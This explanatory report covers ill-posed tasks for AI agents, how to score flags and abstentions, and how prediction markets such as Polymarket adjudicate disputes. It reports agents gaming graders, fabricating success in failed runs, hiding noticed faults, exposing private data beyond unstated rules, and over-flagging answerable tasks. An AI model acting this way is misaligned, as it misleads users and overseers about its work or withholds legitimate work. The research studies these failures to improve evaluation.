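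Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the model GLM-5.3 with the Codex harness. The agent often guessed when the goal was ambiguous. On the tasks with complete records, it used a tool meant for a different goal in 73% of these runs, compared with 5% when the instructions were complete. When the goal was missing, 112 of 141 runs kept to the rules but did not finish the task. The agent asked for information in 55 of these runs but not in the other 57, so the user would not always find out why the task was unfinished.

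The most troubling result came from tasks with missing constraints. Agents finished these tasks as often as the originals, but their success rate was 0% because every finished run broke a rule that the agent had never seen. In one scheduling task, the original instructions forbid opening private profiles. The altered version removes this rule and tells the agent to use any validation material that "appears useful". An agent that follows this advice fails. The 0% is an unfair measure of the agent, since the task's author left out the rule and the grader enforced it anyway.

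GLM-5.3 paired with Codex exposed sensitive data in 95% of its runs with missing constraints, which would do real harm to a user. Agents also asked questions least often when constraints were missing, presumably because nothing in the instructions showed that a rule had been left out. Only the user can reliably supply such a rule, so it should be one of the first things they write down.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average on the complete task. The success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that the user supplies everything the agent lacks and that the agent hasn't already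 done any damage.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs on faulty tasks with one harness, NullClaw, and in about 9% to 11% with the other three. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining the model. Scores on complete tasks were a poor guide to which model to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 84% of the complete tasks and GLM-5.3 on 69%, but GLM-5.3 did better on the faulty tasks, with 24% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 17%.

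### Who pays when an agent carries on

Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for flagging an ill-posed task, so its developer, unlike the user, has little to lose if it carries on instead. In Matter's first experiments, Repo2Run and SetupX marked most of the faked setups as successful. A user who trusted that result would have software that appeared to work but lacked a required component, and might not find out for weeks.

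AI systems also fake success on tasks that may be sound. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs by coding agents that work by typing commands. The fabrication began at about the point where the agent could no longer recover. Most failed runs also kept using computing power long after success was out of reach. Users therefore pay for the wasted work and then have to check the final report themselves.

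A small number of fakes can take up more of a user's time than many flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user needs five minutes to deal with a flag and two hours to discover and undo a faked success. If an agent flags 90 of 100 infeasible tasks and fakes the other 10, the user would spend seven and a half hours on the flags and 20 hours on the fakes. Halving the number of fakes would save more time than halving the time needed to handle each flag.

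When a user underspecifies a task, the harm from an AI agent's wrong guess depends on what the user left out. An agent that misunderstands the goal usually wastes one attempt, and the user can see that the result isn't what they wanted. But if it wrongly assumes it has permission to do something, it may harm people who never dealt with it, such as colleagues whose private profiles it opened. The user may never notice, because the finished work can still look correct.

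### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults make clean experiments because the researchers know what is wrong with each task, but they are more obvious than many natural faults. An agent can easily notice that an essential tool is missing, or that two tests require opposite results once it has read both. In the pylint task, the model was given a reasonable complaint and ordinary code, while the tests that required a particular function name were hidden. The model therefore had no visible fault to flag, so a stop button would not have helped.

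Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine programming problems with naturally occurring faults. The graders for these problems rejected some correct solutions or relied on wrong data. Each model attempted each problem five times per condition. The agents gamed the graders in 23.6% of runs. The rate fell to 15.0% when they had a tool for reporting problems, 9.7% when they had a written policy against gaming, and 5.3% when they had both. A brief instruction in the prompt reduced the rate from 23.6% to 16.9%. On nine sound problems, the rate was close to zero.

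Unlike the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, these problems had correct solutions, so Gomez could check whether reporting interfered with solving them. It didn't seem to, since the agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference that could easily be chance. Of their 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault, and an author could have used nearly all of them to repair a grader.

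Agents often noticed a fault without reporting it. Across conditions, an AI monitor found concerns about the grader in the visible reasoning or code comments of 797 of 1,800 runs, but in only 213 of the submitted answers, although the agents could always have mentioned the problem there. Gomez also describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case in which OpenAI's agents faced tasks that were "impossible as configured" and looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects.

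Her 23.6% is not a typical rate for current models, because she left out six others that had gamed the graders in fewer than 8% of runs. The rate also varied from 2.5% to 77.5% between problems, so a different nine problems could have given a very different average. Natural faults also make gaming harder to judge. In 70 of the 193 runs that she counted as gaming across the four main conditions, the agent broke the rules but also submitted a correct solution, so a user who needed working code would have got it.

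Experiments with planted faults are also a poor guide to how useful flags will be in practice, because natural faults are much rarer. Suppose that 40 tasks in a set of 1,000 are ill-posed, roughly the rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their forecasting questions. An agent that flags 75% of the ill-posed tasks and 5% of the sound ones would raise 30 correct flags and 48 false ones. In an experiment where every task is faulty, all of the same agent's flags would be correct.

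A better test would use naturally occurring faults and their repairs. When an audit finds an ill-posed task, its author can keep the original alongside the repaired version, run agents on both, and count how often they correctly flag the original as faulty and wrongly flag the repaired one. Dan and colleagues' work on SWE-Bench Pro could supply 129 such pairs, in which the original instructions omitted or contradicted something the tests required.

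## Scoring an answerer who says the task is ill-posed

An AI system that reports a fault in a benchmark task usually scores zero, the same as for a wrong answer. A guess can't score lower and might pass. A benchmark author who wants to hear about faults therefore has to reward reporting them more than guessing, without rewarding systems for calling every hard task ill-posed.

### Grading that rewards guessing

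The same incentive discourages models from admitting ignorance, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

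They propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in the question. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero means no penalty, which is ordinary pass-or-fail grading.

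Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". Some leaderboards do penalize wrong guesses. One is AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis.

The scoring also affects which improvements developers adopt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper, tested having a model answer only if two independent attempts agree. This precaution reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a 1-point penalty for errors, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

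### Do models follow the stated scoring?

The 2026 version also gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. Credit of 75% for an abstention creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for an error. All four abstained more often as the credit rose, but when abstaining earned 75% or 90%, each would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

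Smaller models respond much more to the wording of the prompt than to the numbers in it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, though a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. According to Moon, abstention also hardly changed in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which used prompts that were identical except for the stated penalty.

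Training might help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train one model to follow any stated threshold had failed. An author who wants flags should therefore tell the model exactly how to raise one before adjusting the points. A high flag rate also doesn't prove that the model's flags are based on the odds.

### "I don't know" and "this has no answer"

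An answerer who raises a flag is claiming that the task is ill-posed, which gives its author something to repair. Saying "I don't know" only describes the answerer. In the earlier example of the sales export, a novice who doesn't know how to speed it up should say "I don't know". An expert who notices that the instructions forbid any change to the output but also ask for duplicates to be removed should raise a flag.

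Flagging a task as ill-posed and saying "I don't know" also need different scoring. Somebody can check a flag against the task, so the task's author can reward correct flags and penalize false ones. An honest "I don't know" is true even if the task is sound, and a model that is penalized more for saying it than for answering wrongly will go back to guessing.

Research on abstention often treats saying "I don't know" and pointing out a fault in the question as the same behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer, uses an AI judge that makes no distinction between them. Kalai and colleagues' analysis leaves out some ill-posed questions, such as one about "phones" from a user who meant only landlines.

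Better scoring could help, because *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often showed signs of recognizing that a question was unanswerable but still failed to abstain in their final answer.

### When a flag pays

The following rule is a simple illustration, not an established standard. It assumes that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and that the answerer wants the highest expected score. It uses five quantities:

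- q is the answerer's probability that the task is ill-posed.
- s is its chance of passing if the task is sound.
- r is its chance of passing if the task is ill-posed, by luck or by gaming the grader.
- a is the reward for a correct flag.
- c is the penalty for a false flag.

The expected score from answering is (1 − q)s + qr, and from flagging it is qa − (1 − q)c. Flagging is better when:

q(a − r) > (1 − q)(s + c)

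If a is greater than r, this becomes:

q/(1 − q) > (s + c)/(a − r)

The left side is the odds that the task is ill-posed. The right side is the ratio of the answerer's loss from flagging a sound task to its gain from flagging an ill-posed one. If a is no greater than r, the answerer never gains by flagging.

Ordinary benchmarks set a at 0. Since r can't be lower than 0, flagging a task on them never improves the answerer's score, even if the answerer is certain that the task is ill-posed.

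Suppose that a correct flag earns 1 point, a false one loses 0.2 points, and a capable model would pass the task 60% of the time if the task is sound and 10% if it isn't. The right side is then (0.6 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.89, so the model should flag the task when q is above 0.47.

A weak model gives up much less by flagging a hard task as ill-posed. Suppose it would pass a sound version 10% of the time and an ill-posed one never, and false flags carry no penalty. The right side is then 0.1/1, so flagging raises its expected score when q, the probability that the task is ill-posed, is above 0.09. The model should therefore flag even a task that it gives a 90% chance of being sound. Without a penalty for false flags, weak solvers have a reason to call hard tasks ill-posed.

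One remedy is to give some credit for "I don't know". If that answer earns 0.25, this weak model should give it unless q is above 0.25. A stronger model should still attempt any task it has more than a 25% chance of passing.

The author can also encourage flags by making ill-posed tasks harder to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 gamed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. With r at 0.54, the capable model in the example above would need q to exceed 0.63 instead of 0.47. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average gaming rate on those tasks from 33% to 38%, but raised the pass rate on the original tasks only from 80% to 83%. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without reducing performance as hiding them did, although agents could still write code that recognized a particular test.

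### Comparing the scoring designs

The table applies the rule to the same two models. The strong model has s = 0.6 and r = 0.1, and the weak model has s = 0.1 and r = 0. Each figure in the table is the probability of a fault above which flagging has the higher expected score.

| Scoring of flags | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | Never | Never |
| Confirmed flags void the task, no penalty for false flags | 55% | 50% |
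| Full reward, no penalty | 40% | 9% |
| Full reward, penalty of 0.2 | 47% | 23% |
| Full reward, penalty of 1 | 64% | 52% |
| Full reward, penalty of 1, and the model also submits an answer | 53% | 50% |

**A neutral void** removes the task from the flagger's average, which has the same effect as giving the model its average score on the other tasks. The table assumes that this average equals s. The two thresholds are close because the weak model has a low average and so gains little from a void. But a model that averages 0.6 and has only a 5% chance of passing a task would flag it at about an 8% chance of a fault. Someone must also confirm the fault before the task is voided. Otherwise, a model could raise its average by flagging every task it found harder than usual.

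**Rewarding only confirmed flags** prevents this, but the reward then depends on how reliable the confirmation is. If whoever rules on flags wrongly rejects a quarter of the correct ones and applies the 0.2 penalty to them, a correct flag earns 0.7 on average instead of 1. The strong model's threshold then rises from 47% to 57%.

The best way to make the threshold independent of skill is to have the model submit its best attempt along with the flag. If the flag is correct, the model earns a. If the flag is false, the author grades the attempt as usual and subtracts c. Since flagging no longer forfeits the chance of passing a sound task, s drops out of the rule, and flagging raises the expected score when q/(1 − q) exceeds c/(a − r). This suits underspecified tasks, where the model can state an assumption and continue. It's a bad idea when the attempt would use a lot of resources or could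 do damage.

The author could instead ask for the probability that the task is ill-posed, as forecasting platforms do, and score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a model's estimate is 9%, its expected loss under that estimate is about 0.08 for reporting 9%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.91 for reporting 100%. Reporting its actual estimate therefore minimizes its expected loss, however skilled the model is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a Brier score in this way to train models to state their confidence in their answers.

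A program can then apply the threshold, a step the models in Moon's study did badly themselves. But the stated probabilities may need adjusting for each kind of task. When Moon calibrated a similar confidence measure on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the measure did worse at the 75% threshold than offering the words "I abstain".

**A required reason** makes bluffing harder, because a model that is merely stuck has to name a specific fault. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward of this kind. Their unanswerable questions were clearly worded but lacked necessary information, contradicted themselves or rested on a false premise. On these, the model earned 1 point for saying "I don't know" and correctly explaining what was wrong, 0.3 for saying it without a correct explanation, and 0 for anything else. They also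 varied the penalty for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question:

| Model | Unanswerable questions flagged | Flagged with the right reason | Answerable questions flagged | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 50.4% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

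The model found the most unanswerable questions when there was no penalty, but it also rejected over a third of the answerable ones. In a set of 1,000 questions with 40 unanswerable ones, these rates would produce about 33 correct flags and 348 false ones. A penalty of 1 would produce 27 correct flags and 196 false ones, so the author would still have to read about eight flags to find one unanswerable question.

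Rewarding the model for giving the right reason mattered less than first training it on worked examples. When Liang and colleagues removed that reward, the share of unanswerable questions flagged with the right reason fell only from 55.1% to 50.2%. When they skipped the initial training, the model still flagged 65.1% of these questions but gave the right reason for just 8.5%.

The scoring is also flawed because "I don't know" can mean either that the question is unanswerable or that the model doesn't know the answer. When a question was answerable but too hard, the model lost a point for admitting it didn't know and nothing for a wrong guess. Separate replies would have made it possible to penalize false claims that a question is unanswerable without penalizing honest ignorance.

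**A limited number of flags** makes a model save them for the tasks it rates most likely to be ill-posed. With five flags for 100 tasks, the weak model would probably stop flagging tasks that it gives a 10% chance of being ill-posed. But to set the limit, the author has to guess how many tasks are ill-posed. If 16 are, at least 11 will go unreported. Returning each confirmed flag avoids this problem, since the limit then applies only to false flags. A model that attempts each task in a separate session can't compare the tasks or track how many flags remain. In that case, the author could collect a probability for every task and review the tasks with the highest ones.

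**Mixing in known-bad tasks** lets the author measure how well a model flags. Each one should have a sound counterpart of similar difficulty. Suppose a model flags 80% of the known-bad tasks and 10% of their counterparts, then flags 128 of 1,000 tasks whose status is unknown. The estimated share of ill-posed tasks is:

(0.128 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 4%

That would be 40 tasks, of which the model caught 32, and the other 96 flags would be false. If natural faults are harder to notice than planted ones, the true share is higher.

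These designs can be combined. For a benchmark, it seems sensible to require a reason when a model flags a task as ill-posed, give full credit for confirmed flags, penalize false ones substantially, and give a little credit for "I don't know". The benchmark's author can then use tasks known to be ill-posed to check whether models respond as intended.

### Faulty tasks in training

A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average attempts more likely in future.

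Suppose a model attempts a task with contradictory tests ten times. It reports the fault in nine attempts and games the tests in one. The last two columns show how far each reward is from the average.

| Reward for an honest report | Reward for the gamed pass | Each report | The gamed pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

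If nine of ten attempts honestly report that a task is ill-posed and one passes by gaming the test, training with ordinary grading discourages the reports and strongly reinforces the gamed pass. Giving reports half credit weakens this effect but does not remove it. If all ten attempts were honest reports, they would all earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the task, so a faulty task can seem harmless until one attempt passes.

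A reward for flags that is high enough at first may later be too low. Training makes successful workarounds more common, which raises r, and the answerer no longer gains by flagging once r reaches a. So besides rewarding flags, the developer has to repair the task or catch the gamed passes.

Tasks need to be checked during training as well as before it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, describes audits at both stages. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks. Among the public collections, one included problems with empty descriptions, and another lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed. Others leaked the answers, for example by leaving the correct fix in the software's version history.

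Repairing a faulty task can introduce new faults. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined coding tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions and had AI models write stricter tests. Of these new tests, 61.9% rejected the known correct solution. A developer should check that each repaired test accepts that solution before using the test in training.

### Rewarding honest reports of failure

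If training rewards only success, chance largely determines whether a model reports its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model could already report failure, but the reward ignored such reports. The trained versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but reported anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding, produced a similarly wide range, from 19% to 85%.

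Directly rewarding a model for reporting that a task is ill-posed can teach it to give up. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to cross a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. Success earned 1 point, an error earned 0, and a retreat earned something in between. Under a standard training method, the program soon learned to always retreat when a retreat earned 0.3 or more, and almost stopped retreating when it earned 0.1.

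A program early in training has the same problem as the weak solver. It rarely succeeds, so even a modest reward for calling the task ill-posed exceeds what it can expect from trying. Once it calls every task ill-posed, it no longer produces the successes that would teach it to try.

Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximizing a different quantity, where c now stands for the weight on avoiding errors:

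(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the training keeps pushing the model to try. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. That is a good trade if errors do serious harm, but the model had solved at most 20.9% of the problems before, so it lost at least about 15% of its correct answers.

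This training rewards a model for recognizing that it can't solve a problem, which is different from recognizing that nobody can. Some of the caution still carried over to the unanswerable and underspecified questions in *AbstentionBench*. There, a score that accounts for both missed and unnecessary abstentions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.472 at a mildly cautious setting to 0.677 at the most cautious one.

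*TIAR* (2026) proposes raising the reward for abstaining as a model's success rate on a question falls, up to full credit when every attempt fails. Abstaining would then earn the same reward on a sound but very hard task as on an impossible one, so the model would gain nothing by telling them apart.

If a model is trained on matched pairs of a faulty task and its repaired version, and earns credit for flagging only the faulty one, it can't do well by flagging whatever it finds difficult. The proportion of unanswerable questions in training also matters. It was about 30% in Liang and colleagues' reinforcement training, and a model that learns this rate will probably flag too many questions in a set where only 4% are unanswerable.

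## Who rules on a disputed task, and whether its rules may change midway

Rewarding correct flags works only if someone can reliably decide which flags are correct. Someone has to make a similar decision whenever traders dispute the outcome of a prediction market, and the people who decide can sometimes profit from their own ruling.

### Four possible adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Who pays for the ruling | Who could gain from a biased one |
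|---|---|---|
| The author | The author, in time | The author, who may have a bond at stake or want to avoid admitting a mistake |
| Platform staff | The platform, and its users through fees | The platform, if one outcome would please a large customer |
| Token holders | Whoever loses the dispute, and voters in the minority | Voters who have bet on the outcome |
| An AI model | Whoever runs the model | The model's developer, if the model is judging another of its products |

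Task authors know what they meant, so they can rule on disputes quickly and cheaply, as question creators do on Manifold. But a user who judges an AI agent's work and pays only for what they accept saves money by rejecting it.

Kalshi settles its own markets, so traders have to trust a single company, though it normally earns the same fees whichever side wins. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for the financial magazine Barron's, Devor (2026) quotes a Kalshi spokesperson as saying that the company's contracts contain provisions for "all possible event scenarios". No contract can cover every scenario, which is presumably why Kalshi also has a committee for ambiguous outcomes.

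Polymarket leaves most disputes to holders of UMA's token. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, explains that this strengthened the company's legal argument that it was a decentralized offshore system outside the reach of the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA.

An AI model is by far the cheapest adjudicator. UMA's tool, OOTruthBot, costs about half a cent per question and is right about 90% of the time, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

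### How UMA reaches a ruling

1. **Proposal.** Someone posts the usual $750 bond and proposes an outcome. The reward for an unchallenged proposal is $2, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*.
2. **Challenge and reset.** The first challenge, backed by a matching bond, cancels the original request for an outcome and creates a new one, so that someone can make a better proposal.
3. **Debate.** If someone challenges the second proposal too, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence on UMA's Discord server.
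4. **Vote.** Token holders who have staked their tokens, meaning that they have locked them up as a deposit, submit encrypted votes during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24. Each token counts as one vote.
5. **Penalties.** The losing side of the dispute forfeits its bond, part of which goes to the winner, as OpenZeppelin (2023), a security company that audited UMA's contracts, describes. Voters who chose the losing answer or missed the vote lose 0.1% of their stake, which goes to the voters in the majority.

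The reward is so small that proposing an outcome is profitable only for someone who is almost certain of it. Someone who risks $750 to earn $2 loses money on average if more than about 0.27% of their proposals fail. Actual proposals seem to be about this reliable. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed Polymarket's settlement records through November 2025. Among settled requests on the newest contracts, between 99.76% and 99.90% of first proposals matched the final outcome in each month from September to November.

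The reset also appears to prevent many votes. Of the 1,604 challenges in these records, 253 came after a reset, so roughly four in five first challenges did not lead to a second. When there was a second challenge, settlement typically took another three to four days.

### Why voters follow the expected majority

UMA defines the correct vote as the majority's choice, so a voter avoids the penalty by predicting how others will vote.

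Let m be a voter's probability that Yes will win, R the reward for voting with the majority and L the penalty for voting against it. If R is the same for either answer, the expected payoffs are:

Voting Yes: mR − (1 − m)L

Voting No: (1 − m)R − mL

The difference between them is (2m − 1)(R + L), which is positive whenever m is above one half. The formula does not include the voter's own opinion of the right answer.

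Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens and expects 20% of the voting stake to end up on the losing side. The penalty for losing is 10 tokens, and the reward for winning is 2.5, because the losers' penalties are divided among four times as many tokens. The voter is convinced the answer is Yes but thinks Yes has only a 30% chance of winning. Voting Yes would then lose 6.25 tokens on average, while voting No would lose only 1.25.

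This can still produce accurate rulings. UMA's *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0* calls the vote a "schelling point" system. A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If a market asks who won a football match, every voter can look up the score and expect everyone else to report it. If the wording is ambiguous, no answer is obvious, and voters have to look for other clues about how the majority will vote.

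In March 2026, traders bet about $12 million on whether US President Donald Trump would talk to Chinese President Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a call. On March 29, a voter with roughly 10% of the voting power announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the market's estimate of Yes rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Encrypting the votes could not prevent this, because voters can still announce them. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Devor reports that dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to No.

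The same incentive discourages people from voting that a question is ill-posed. Even if most voters think nobody can determine the answer, each will vote Yes or No if they expect the others to. In 2024, UMA voters ruled on whether Trump's son Barron had been involved in launching a cryptocurrency token. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the question was ambiguous and that voters considered No "the least bad answer". Polymarket disagreed with the ruling and refunded traders.

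### Voters who have bet on the outcome

UMA's voters can rule on their own bets, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, though many of them may not have bet on the markets they ruled on. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

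Devor found conflicts more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had settled, 36 had voters with active bets, and those voters always voted for the outcome they had bet on. The Journal's figure may be lower partly because many disputes end before a vote. The vote therefore isn't an independent check on the traders, although the matching votes don't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is Yes would both bet on Yes and vote for it.

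In response, Polymarket told Barron's that penalties give voters "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome", whatever bets they hold. It added that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote over the previous 12 months. Lambur replied that the conflicted votes had not changed any results.

The penalty alone is too small to support Polymarket's argument. Someone with $1 million of staked tokens loses about $1,000 by voting against the majority. If they also hold shares that would pay $100,000, voting for their own side is profitable if it raises that side's chance of winning by more than about one percentage point. A small voter can rarely affect the result this much, but someone with 10% of the votes probably can.

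A better defence is that dishonest rulings could reduce the value of the voters' own tokens. If one bad ruling lowered the token's price by 1%, the same voter would lose another $10,000. This protection weakens as the bets grow relative to the total value of the tokens. In May 2026, all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, while the market on an Iran peace deal that Dina described had drawn $345 million in trades. Trading volume overstates the amount at stake, because traders can buy and sell the same share many times, but the gap is still some reason for concern. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

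Lambur's reply doesn't fully answer the concern either. Even if conflicted votes are too few to decide a result directly, a large voter can influence others by announcing a choice early, as in the market on Trump and Xi.

A prominent voter known as "Scout", whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, defended voting on markets where he held positions. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since people who follow a subject closely are more likely to bet on it. The operator of an AI benchmark can avoid this choice by paying qualified reviewers who gain nothing from either ruling.

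### Changing the rules after people have committed

Polymarket sometimes publishes clarifications, labeled "Additional context", after trading has begun. According to its documentation, they are for rare, unforeseen circumstances and should not change the question's basic intent.

Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from question creators on 1,350 of 185,550 questions, or about 0.7%. Linking each clarification to the requests for an outcome on the same question produced 1,711 pairs, because a question that had been reset had more than one request:

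| When the clarification appeared | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 58 | 3.4% |
| After the request, before the first proposed outcome | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a challenge or the end of the challenge period | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the next proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After that next proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After the request had settled | 51 | 3.0% |

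The 83% figure is less alarming than it may seem because Polymarket's newer contracts create the request when they set up the question, often days before anyone can know the answer. Most clarifications therefore came before anyone had proposed an outcome, although traders may already have bought shares.

These records don't show when the outside event happened, and that timing matters more for fairness. A note published while the outcome is still unknown gives both sides the same warning, but if its writer already knows what happened, the note can decide who wins. The notes on Trump's call and on Strategy's bitcoin sale both came after the news that traders were arguing about. Nechepurenko also warns that timing alone doesn't show whether a clarification caused a dispute or changed a price.

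Suppose a trader buys 1,000 Yes shares at $0.70, and a clarification then lowers the price to $0.05. The trader loses $650, and whoever holds the matching No shares gains the same amount. Anyone who learned of the clarification a few minutes early could have bought No shares at about $0.30 and sold them at about $0.95. The question's author pays none of the trader's loss, even if the original wording caused the problem.

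A market can't easily protect people who bought before the change, because their shares are identical to those sold afterwards and must settle under the same rules. It can pause trading before it publishes a note, which prevents a race to buy but doesn't compensate anyone.

Attempts at an AI task are easier to separate by version, because an author can grade each one under the version the system received. If a benchmark author adds a missing function name, models tested afterwards have an easier task than those tested before. The author should rerun the earlier models on the new version before comparing them with the later ones. When a user changes an agent's instructions halfway through a job, the work already done should be judged under the old instructions.

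Some notes that look like clarifications are rulings. An author could have written the rule "Only calls that both governments confirm will count" before the month began, but Polymarket's note that there was no consensus of credible reporting applied the existing rule to the evidence. UMA's voters remained the formal adjudicators, but the company had in effect told them its answer. An author who wants an independent ruling should limit clarifications to statements that would have made sense before the event.

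### Should intent or wording decide?

Osipovich and Kessler describe a trader who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. The bettor read the rules carefully and disagreed. A strict reader would ask whether Hezbollah had agreed to anything, while someone who looked to the market's purpose might ask whether the truce covered the fighting traders had in mind.

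The main argument for following the wording is that people can read it before they commit. Following it also limits the adjudicator's freedom to pick a favourite outcome. But even clear wording can fail to capture what a question was meant to measure. A question on whether Congress will pass a bill with a particular number resolves to No if lawmakers move the same text into a larger bill and pass that instead. A forecaster who correctly predicted the new law would get a bad score.

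A common compromise is to follow the wording when it is clear and the author's intent when it isn't. But people disagree about which wording is clear, and after the event each side has a reason to read the text as clearly in its favour. An author who explains the intent only then may also have a stake in the answer.

It would help if the author wrote down the question's purpose at the start. For the bill, the author could write, "This question is about whether the bill's main provisions become law, under any bill number." Forecasters can then take the purpose into account, and the adjudicator doesn't have to ask the author later.

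A benchmark grader should penalize a model only for failing to do what the task's wording asks, because the model has no other way to learn what the author wanted. An agent working for a user should pay more attention to intent, because the user wants a useful result and can answer questions.

### AI models as adjudicators

The most favourable result for AI adjudicators comes from Wen and colleagues. They asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets, using a web search limited to information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted.

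| Model | Agreed with UMA | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, so a model that copied every ruling, including any mistaken ones, would score 100%. The models may also have found traders' comments or market prices that showed which side people expected to win. And if, say, 80% of the disputes had ended in No, a program that always answered No would have scored 80%. The results show that a model can often reproduce a ruling at low cost, but not that its rulings would be fairer.

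*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested whether several models resolve questions more accurately together than alone. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B received the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. When the models answered separately and the system weighted their votes by confidence, the combined answer matched Kalshi's outcome 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

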